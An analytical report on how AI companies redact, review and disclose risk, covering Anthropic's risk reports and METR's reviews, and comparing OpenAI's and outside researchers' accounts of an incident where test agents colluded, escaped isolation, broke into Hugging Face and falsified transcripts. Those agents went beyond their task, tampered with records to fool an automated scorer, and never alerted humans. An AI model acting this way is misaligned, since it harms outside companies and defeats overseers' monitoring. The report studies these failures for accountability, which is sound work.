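| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
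| Meta, version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without risk levels |

None of these companies has a category for a seizure of power by its own leaders or by a government that buys its models. The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the power-hungry chief executive of a leading AI company seizes control when the chance comes. The scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead, since close competitors would make it harder for any one group to act against the government and civil society.

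Anthropic comes closest to covering this. Its July 2026 policy recommends that once AI can automate research, companies should be able to stop any employee from using it to cause a catastrophe, "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. Its plans for itself include logging all critical development work and searching the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), however, in May 2025 it had narrowed one of its security standards to exclude the threat from all sophisticated insiders, where previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state.

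A company's chief executive has an interest in how the company describes this risk, and usually has a say in it. At Anthropic, the chief executive helps propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. But there are also innocent reasons for the gap. Companies build their frameworks around what a model can do, and they can test whether a model helps with a virus far more easily than whether a chief executive would abuse it. Dealing with such abuse would also depend more on company law and government oversight than on technical safeguards.

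The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on a researcher's own blog, Windows on Theory, lists concentration of power alongside misuse and loss of control. A disclaimer says the opinions do not represent OpenAI or Harvard. Among the dangers it describes is a democratic government using AI agents against its political opponents. The agents would not leak the plan or resign, as human officials might. The author also expects strong pressure on companies to supply models that refuse fewer requests for classified work.

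OpenAI sells to the American government, so this scenario involves a kind of customer it has. The essay is evidence that people close to a frontier company can publish such a scenario, at least under their own names. It also argues for releasing advanced models widely, which would suit OpenAI's business. It describes the most likely bad outcome as a "hot mess" of job losses, a terrorist attack, panicked restrictions and an arms race with China, with no single cause. No framework has a category for that either, and it is hard to see how one could.

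### Who can stop a paper

Most companies check research for trade secrets and legal problems before publication. In December 2020 Reuters, citing internal documents, reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects. The list of subjects had dozens of entries, including three countries (China, Iran and Israel), the oil industry, insurance, religion, location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

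A list like this affects scenarios before anyone writes them. A researcher who wants to describe how a recommendation system could inflame a conflict involving Israel must first speak to public relations, and may choose another example to save time. It is harder to judge why each entry is on the list. Iran, for example, could be there because of American sanctions rather than any concern for Google's goodwill in the country.

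Reuters also compared the draft and published versions of a study of recommendation systems. A senior manager had said it should "strike a positive tone", while adding that this didn't mean hiding from the real problems. The draft warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. The published version said that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and it no longer credited the Google researchers. Because both the instruction and the change are on record, this is about the strongest evidence of softening that an outsider could expect to find.

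Google may have changed that process since then. Competition is a newer reason to hold papers back. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite journalists who suggest the company was deliberately publishing less. They think its shift from pure research to building the Gemini models also contributed.

At OpenAI, the dispute has been about economics. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied internally that OpenAI should talk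 about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was the one releasing the technology. The company said it had widened the team's scope.

Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company, but it is awkward for researchers, who may find harms that nobody yet knows how to fix. No blocked paper has become public, so the case rests on testimony. OpenAI has since paid outsiders to study jobs and benefits through grants it announced in August 2026, and it will have less control over what they conclude.

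### What staff may say after they leave

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Vox revealed in May of that year that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Within days the company dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

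The effect of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement on scenarios is unusually easy to trace in the case of Daniel Kokotajlo. He refused to sign it and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which wrote a scenario about a power-hungry chief executive. Nobody knows how many people signed the agreement and then wrote nothing.

OpenAI has replaced the old terms with a Raising Concerns Policy, and its Preparedness Framework refers staff to that policy if they think the company has broken its own safety rules. The policy lets staff complain inside the company but does not give anyone a right to publish. Anthropic goes further, saying it will not use non-disparagement terms in a way that discourages current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and that no such clause will stop them from disclosing that the clause exists.

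Both companies still have confidentiality rules, which can cover the facts that would make a scenario specific. A former employee may be free to say that a company is careless but not to name the customer whose account a thief used. Current employees can say even less, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed.

### Whether talk of extinction helps the industry

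Many critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating catastrophic risks rather than playing them down. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. The tobacco industry answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He says AI executives do something new by advertising a danger far greater than the one regulators had in mind, which also suggests that only the executives can control it.

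Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, so his organisation mainly works on present harms. His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models, but none of them paused. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules. He writes that months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

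ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, and it gave politicians their own reason to worry about more powerful systems. Kayser-Bril has no document showing that a company adopted the strategy, and he doubts that executives met to agree on it. The idea is also older than the products. Strauss and colleagues trace it to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and cite work by Yudkowsky from 2002.

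The research counts partly support him, because companies' papers do concentrate on models before release and neglect the harms that arise once those models are on the market. But universities neglect those harms almost as much, even though they have no products to protect. Strauss and colleagues reply that the same philosophy spread to universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If so, belief explains the pattern at least as well as the profit motive does.

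Other evidence fits Kayser-Bril's argument less well. If frightening scenarios were simply good for business, Cohere would hardly dismiss them, and Meta would not have waited until the second version of its framework to add loss of control. The Windows on Theory essay, whose writer has a tie to OpenAI, considers AI takeover less likely than the best-known scenarios suggest and opposes broad restrictions based on "hypothetical risks". Fear of catastrophe has also produced laws, including one that lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Kayser-Bril could fairly answer that such fines are small for these companies, and that rules about a future catastrophe cost them less than rules about products already on sale.

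He and the people who accuse companies of softening may both be partly right, depending on who causes the harm. The catastrophes that companies write about are usually caused by a terrorist, a hacker or the AI system itself. Strauss and colleagues found that companies focus their disclosures on malicious users and pass over ordinary commercial use that could do as much damage. A scenario about a bioterrorist makes the model look powerful and the company look vigilant, whereas one about a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot, as families have alleged in lawsuits against Character.ai, attributes the harm to the product working as sold.

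Some companies still respond to claims of present harm as the tobacco industry did, by disputing the evidence. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Lawsuits eventually forced the tobacco companies to hand over internal papers that showed what they had known. The cases against chatbot makers may also bring out internal papers, which would be a better test of motive than any count of published work.

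## How company risk reports are redacted and reviewed

A company that publishes a risk report must decide how much of it to redact. The report assesses the severe risks of the company's models and its safeguards against them, so an honest one contains some facts that would help attackers or rivals and others that would only embarrass the company. Anthropic's redactions can be studied in the most detail, because the company has published its reasons for redacting text and has let an outside group compare the full report with the public version.

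### From draft to public text

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use, whereas a system card covers one new release.

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then approve the text. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a say over who sits on the board, receive it afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

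Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redaction in its first risk report, a pilot published that October. It removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercial secrets without a "commensurate public benefit". The second ground is openly commercial, so a cut made for that reason is softening if the missing text matters to the risk. The ground applies only if someone also judges that the public would gain too little from reading the passage.

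Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 used the same two grounds. The July policy is broader, allowing redactions for legal reasons, including contracts with other organisations, and to protect public safety, personal privacy, trade secrets or "other confidential business information". The list is not exhaustive, and the commercial ground no longer includes the limit about public benefit. That limit is now a question for outside reviewers, who must judge whether the redactions balance Anthropic's interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.

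The policy also gives "organizations with whom we work" as an example of what Anthropic may redact. In the invented theft of Corvane's model, that would cover Tellmark, the customer whose account the thief used. The public would learn that something had been redacted and get a short justification, which Anthropic warns will in many cases be "very high-level".

Inside Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the final unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. A manager who wanted to pass off an embarrassing fact as a trade secret would have to expect some of those 200 people to notice. But they work for Anthropic and can't show the redacted passage to anyone outside the company.

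Anthropic must get an outside review only if one of the models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess" the conclusions. It could therefore heavily redact a report on less capable models without having to show it to an outsider. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

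### The first report and its redactions

Anthropic gave both versions of the pilot report to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of the organisation using it and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions "relatively small". Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data and trains its models, how one model generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It marked every redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this publicly, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed.

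METR agreed that all the missing text fell under one of the two stated grounds and thought publishing it would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. In each case, it judged that the benefit to transparency or safety would have been marginal or negative.

Some redactions affected the argument. Anthropic had cut its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed this information to judge whether the conclusions held for both models, and asked for a summary. The published report then gave some details about Opus 4.1 and mentioned that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4, but did not include the estimate.

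METR's review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4 is the best case for outside review. METR could tell readers which redactions mattered without revealing what they contained, and it got Anthropic to publish a little more. It also criticised Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because Anthropic had not made clear which tasks counted. METR thought the model could in theory act on bad motives without writing them down, and that Anthropic's tests would then miss them. It still agreed that the risk was low.

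An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. In response, Anthropic fixed some of them in its draft, and the published review listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones.

### What changed in February and August 2026

Anthropic published two risk reports in February 2026. It removed five passages from the *Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, but let METR read them. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was longer and also covered chemical and biological weapons and AI that automates research. Its table of contents lists "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on levels of protection and one on guarding the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it. Readers may guess that the redacted appendix concerned security, but they can't be sure because Anthropic removed its title too.

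A reviewer who looked only at redactions would have had no reason to notice another difference between the pilot report and its successors. In October Anthropic examined nine routes by which a model could contribute to catastrophe, but in February it examined only eight. It dropped the route in which a model deliberately leaks its developer's secrets. In October Anthropic had described this route as the one it was least able to rule out, but also as the one furthest removed from catastrophe, which is a good reason to drop it.

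Anthropic's August 2026 report has 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. The company cut one incident from it completely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) places the incident in section 2.23.1.2, within the part about how the company monitors its own use of AI.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6, then all the risks in Anthropic's policy | All the risks in Anthropic's policy |
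| Known redactions | Technical details of training, differences between models, research progress | Five passages in the first report, a whole appendix in the second | Includes one entire incident |
| What the public can learn about them | Where each cut is, and the general kind of content | That an appendix existed, without its title | That there was an incident, and that a Claude model thought it important |
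| Who commented on redactions | METR and an internal team | Anthropic promised to ask internal and external reviewers about the first report | A Claude model |

The omissions have grown from details within an argument to a whole appendix and then a whole incident. Three sets of documents are too few to show a trend, and the later reports also disclose much more.

Anthropic's August report contains admissions that would be hard to explain if the company redacted mainly to protect its reputation. Anthropic admitted that it had repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to the system that rewards them in training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. The error affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. In another case, an employee's unmonitored AI agent started other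 agents in a sensitive part of the company's computer system, and those agents deleted other people's computing jobs. Anthropic also found that it had again trained models on transcripts of AI deception that it had meant to filter out.

thezvi had expected little from these reports and changed his mind, provided that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it". The company calls the failures it published a "representative sample", and it chose the sample.

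### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR also reviewed the part of the February *Risk Report* on automated research. Anthropic had concluded there that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. The argument had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
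3. AI research is likely to be automated before other dangerous fields, so it serves as an early warning for them.
4. The risk from automated research in every field is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to show its limits, so the first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. The result would have looked the same if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, which is not very low.

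The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It began by telling employees that their replies would help to rule a higher level of danger in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

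Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but told METR privately that one of the five participants had never answered the question directly. METR judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. This is a small example of how a public summary can make an unclear answer sound reassuring. Haste could explain the error as well as a commercial motive could.

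METR also found gaps later in the argument, although Anthropic had not redacted anything from the scenario. Anthropic gave no explicit case for the third step. It also overlooked that AI could cause the harm by speeding up research enormously before automating all of it. Progress might still become dangerously fast if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

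METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field. But METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

A check on what a company has removed from a report doesn't establish whether the rest is sound. METR found the redactions in the pilot report fair but some of the reasoning overconfident. It later found that the section on automated research presented its evidence clearly, but that the argument did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had not asked METR to assess any redactions in that section.

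METR's review also did not cover everything left out of the public text. The section on automated research relied on internal tests and monitoring results that Anthropic never included in the report. METR saw some of this material but did not assess whether it should have been made public.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing. It also let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if none was published. METR wants to end the general veto in future. Under Anthropic's July policy, formal reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like.

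METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the expected corrections. Unlike with most reviews, readers can compare the two to see which criticisms the company had answered.

### The fact that nobody had redacted

The most serious omission from the February report became public in August. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. They had been vetted by outside firms, many of which could not have screened out even the least capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

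A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the record of suspicious conversations. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 were tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

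The February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. A review of redactions could not have found the mistake, because the report's writers apparently did not know the information they had left out. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in August that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

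Between the two reports, Anthropic also changed its danger threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August the company wrote that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who sees only that no model crossed the threshold would not know that it had changed. Anthropic announced the change publicly and said it was meant to follow the real threat more closely. thezvi accepts that the new wording describes a main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes.

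A company can also publish a higher risk rating when it has a reasonable case for a lower one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Senior people had argued on both sides. The company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but chose the higher one because it had become less certain.

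### A Claude model reviews its maker

That disagreement is public because the August report includes an unusual review. Anthropic gave a copy of its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, code and staff messages. At Anthropic's request, the model spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft's section on misalignment misrepresented the facts, left any out or redacted too much.

The model's review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful. It then made three criticisms. Part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training. The last was about the incident that Anthropic had cut completely. The model rated it among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models behave, and argued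 that Anthropic could have published a more general account without the sensitive details.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

The review is very useful for searching for omissions. No outside reviewer has described having such wide access to Anthropic's internal messages, and few people could read as much in 24 minutes. Outsiders can also check some of its findings. For example, Anthropic's account of the repeated filtering failures elsewhere in the report supports the second criticism.

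Mythos 5's review is worth much less as assurance that the report is honest. Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions, decided what it could read and could have declined to publish the review. The report is partly about whether Claude models, including Mythos 5, can be trusted. If Mythos 5 were hiding something, its approval would be worthless on that question. Its criticisms are more believable than its praise because they went against Anthropic's interest. But a model asked to look for faults will often produce some, and nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether the missing incident is as important as Mythos 5 claimed.

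A human reviewer can defend a judgement in public and has a reputation to lose. The Trust could have asked for a human reviewer but had not done so when the report appeared, and thezvi thinks it should next time. Someone outside Anthropic who read the account of the incident missing from the report could settle whether a shortened version would have been safe to publish.

### What other companies and the law allow

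Anthropic's rivals have given outsiders less to compare. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly publish their risk assessments one model at a time. OpenAI has also worked with METR, which evaluated GPT-5 using a list of factual questions similar to the one it used for Anthropic's pilot report. The Next Web found in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic therefore looks worse in a simple count of admitted failures, which gives the others a commercial reason not to follow its example.

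California's SB 53 would let companies withhold much of the same material. It allows them to redact trade secrets without weighing those secrets against the public's interest. Anthropic's original rule was stricter on this point. But SB 53 does require companies to keep the redacted text for five years, so a court or regulator could compare the versions long after publication.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, also allowed redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, but it gave the state's attorney general the right to see a company's safety plan with almost nothing removed. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the full report behind a company's public summary, unless national security law forbids it.

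These arrangements can work well for a regulator with enough expert staff to read what it receives. They do little for a customer or foreign government that has only the public version, and they can't reveal scenarios the company never wrote down.

### Why a share prospectus lists more risks

Investors also read risk reports, and they may want different things from them than other readers do. A company can use the same report to promote a model and to warn about it. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a stronger internal model, Model 2, which it did not plan to release. A commenter on thezvi's post argued that a company a few months from going public had every reason to make the model sound impressive, so Anthropic's modest description was probably accurate.

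Once a company sells shares, American securities law gives it a strong reason to list its risks. The prospectus must describe the main risks to the investment, and under the Securities Act of 1933 buyers can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A clear warning also helps the company in court. If the prospectus said that its best model might be stolen, investors will find it harder to argue after a theft that they were misled. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to cut a customer's name from its risk report but add a page to its prospectus about the risk of losing major customers.

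More warnings don't necessarily make better scenarios. A company is safest from lawsuits if it mentions every danger in broad terms, so prospectuses list many things that "could" happen, usually without a date or a probability. Companies also describe harm in terms of what shareholders would lose. A prospectus might present an epidemic that a chatbot helped start as a source of lawsuits, new regulation and lower sales.

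## Two reports on one incident at OpenAI

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports on the same failure at the company. METR's reviews of Anthropic commented on a text Anthropic had written, but here the outside researchers wrote their own account, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that each work on a task alone) on a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but more than a thousand began exchanging messages. Some got online, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible,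 and announced this the next day.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and worked for METR on contract. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

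OpenAI limited the team to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read was from 7 July or later. This left out May and early June, when agents in training were already leaving one another messages, and 14 to 19 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had reasons for both limits. By its account, a model first gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July.

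The two sides also agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The other six resembled questions that METR had already published as a guide to such investigations, but three from METR's list were missing:

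- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour.

The team agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs either.

METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the terms. It also commented on several drafts, and the team changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

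In return, OpenAI gave the team the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record everything an agent did along with its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth.

After the first visit, which lasted two days, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. After the extra visits, the final set covered a little over 90 percent. The team learned only at that point that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which was one of the report's most worrying findings.

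### What the redaction statement covers

The outside report opens by stating that, apart from redactions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The team and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each important redaction. The team could not honestly have made this statement if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it.

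Most of the redactions the team did note were made to protect intellectual property, a commercial reason. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the team's private report, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed figures on the size of the experiments, details of how often the agents' workspaces restarted, and some context on how it had trained and used the internal model that led the attack.

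The team thought the details of the restarts were immaterial. The training of a model that went on to attack another company is relevant to the risk, so that redaction counts as softening, even if OpenAI had a good commercial reason for it. Readers can at least see that something was redacted.

The assurance is limited. The team judged a fact's importance by whether it mattered to the team's conclusions on the seven agreed questions, so a fact that showed only how well OpenAI's managers had responded would not count as important. The assurance also doesn't cover changes of tone or emphasis, or any record that OpenAI never handed over.

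### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI wrote one report and could redact the other, so anything that appears only in the outside report is something OpenAI allowed to be published. Differences between the two can show what OpenAI preferred not to write itself, but not what it withheld from the public. The reports are also not fully independent, because OpenAI drew on the outside team's findings, though the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

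| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Likeliest reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | Scope |
| Scale | Systems and files affected, with no total for agents | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack, over 70,000 messages and files | Method |
| Aim of the attack | To find answers to the test | Mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer | Method, perhaps reputation |
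| Agents' own words | One request for a file, from May | Dozens of quotations and paraphrases | Reputation or legal caution |
| False records | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors see | False entries in at least 96 transcripts | Unclear |
| Staff decisions | Several, including one to let a test continue | Little beyond the pause and restart of testing | Scope |
| Role of training | Evidence that training rewarded similar behaviour | Not examined | Scope |
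| Names | Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal, but also "Organization 1" | Hugging Face and Modal, with other services removed | Goodwill, perhaps security |

The two reports measured the incident's scale differently. OpenAI counted the damage, as a security team would. Its agents ran code on 41 of the units, or "workers", that process data for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. The outside team counted agents and messages because it had set out to study how agents behave together. "Seven hundred agents" makes a more alarming headline than "41 workers", but OpenAI could probably have redacted the number of agents and did not.

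**Aim and reasoning.** OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, and discussed it under "reward hacking", a familiar problem in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got it. Most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

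The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The team had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the sorting closely. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. OpenAI's version therefore simplifies the incident, but has some basis. It also makes the incident look more ordinary, because a company can restrict access to answers to keep agents from stealing them, but it is harder to keep agents from deceiving the scorer.

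The agents' own words leave a stronger impression than either summary. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

OpenAI's report contains nothing like this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that the report also left out messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. The messages were already public, so secrecy can't explain the omission, but concern for OpenAI's reputation might. Legal caution might also explain it, because outside lawyers helped run OpenAI's response, and an agent's admission that it had no permission would help anyone who wanted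 to sue.

The two reports appear to conflict about false records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but neither report explains this. OpenAI may also not have revised its text in time, since the outside team made the discovery only in mid-August. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. Reassuringly, both reports agree that the agents' chains of thought openly discussed the tampering, which seemed meant to fool the automated scorer rather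 than people.

**Staff decisions.** OpenAI wrote far more about its staff's decisions than the outside team did, though concern for its reputation alone would have led it to write least about them. In late May one of its internal teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

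These admissions are the best evidence of candour in OpenAI's report, but they have gaps. OpenAI did not explain the advice of 27 June, and wrote only that the importance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible. It is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this part of the account, because it was outside the agreed scope of the outside team's work.

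**Causes.** Both reports attribute the incident to impossible tasks and the long time agents had to work on them. ExploitGym's creators thought that 30 to 40 percent of its targets might be impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The 22 percent is not directly comparable to the 30 to 40 percent, because an agent may solve a task in a way its creators did not intend.

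Only OpenAI wrote about training, and its findings were unflattering. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating. In one of the training runs for the model that led the attack, attempts to explore forbidden parts of the computer system became more common, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

Yet OpenAI called the incident an outlier, caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That wording fits the break-in better than the behaviour that led to it. Several OpenAI researchers told the outside team that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. It seems most likely that OpenAI chose the phrase to protect its reputation. It may have meant only that so many things seldom go wrong at once, but a planner who took "rare" literally would underestimate the chance of a repeat.

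OpenAI added that its commercial products have safeguards that were missing from the test. In early experiments, it found that an agent with the instructions and software used in its products was over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside its task. The outside team did not test this, but it thought the usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

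OpenAI named JFrog, which makes the internal service that the agents took over, and Modal, which rents out computing power. Agents had broken into an application that a Modal customer was running. OpenAI quoted Modal as saying that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

Another company appears only as "Organization 1". Agents used a leaked password to enter the account of one of its customers and stored stolen data there for several days. OpenAI found no evidence of other harm to the company. Its position was much like Modal's, but it stayed anonymous. The reason may be the one the outside team gave for omitting some services, which was that nobody had yet publicly linked them to the incident.

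A rule like that protects a company that did nothing wrong. It may also help security, because naming the company might prompt thieves to look for more leaked passwords, though the same could happen to Hugging Face. The rule is bad for Organization 1's other customers, who, like Tellmark in the invented theft, don't know that they should check their accounts.

The model that led the attack has no public name either. OpenAI described it as a research model that it never intended to release. But OpenAI stopped work on "derivative models" without identifying them, and the outside team was not allowed to investigate whether the model had helped to train a product, for example by generating data, which a customer would reasonably want to know. OpenAI was more open about a different internal model that regained control of one of its services on 19 July. It acknowledged that this model belonged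 to the same family as its next commercial model, Astra.

### Whether the outside report was independent

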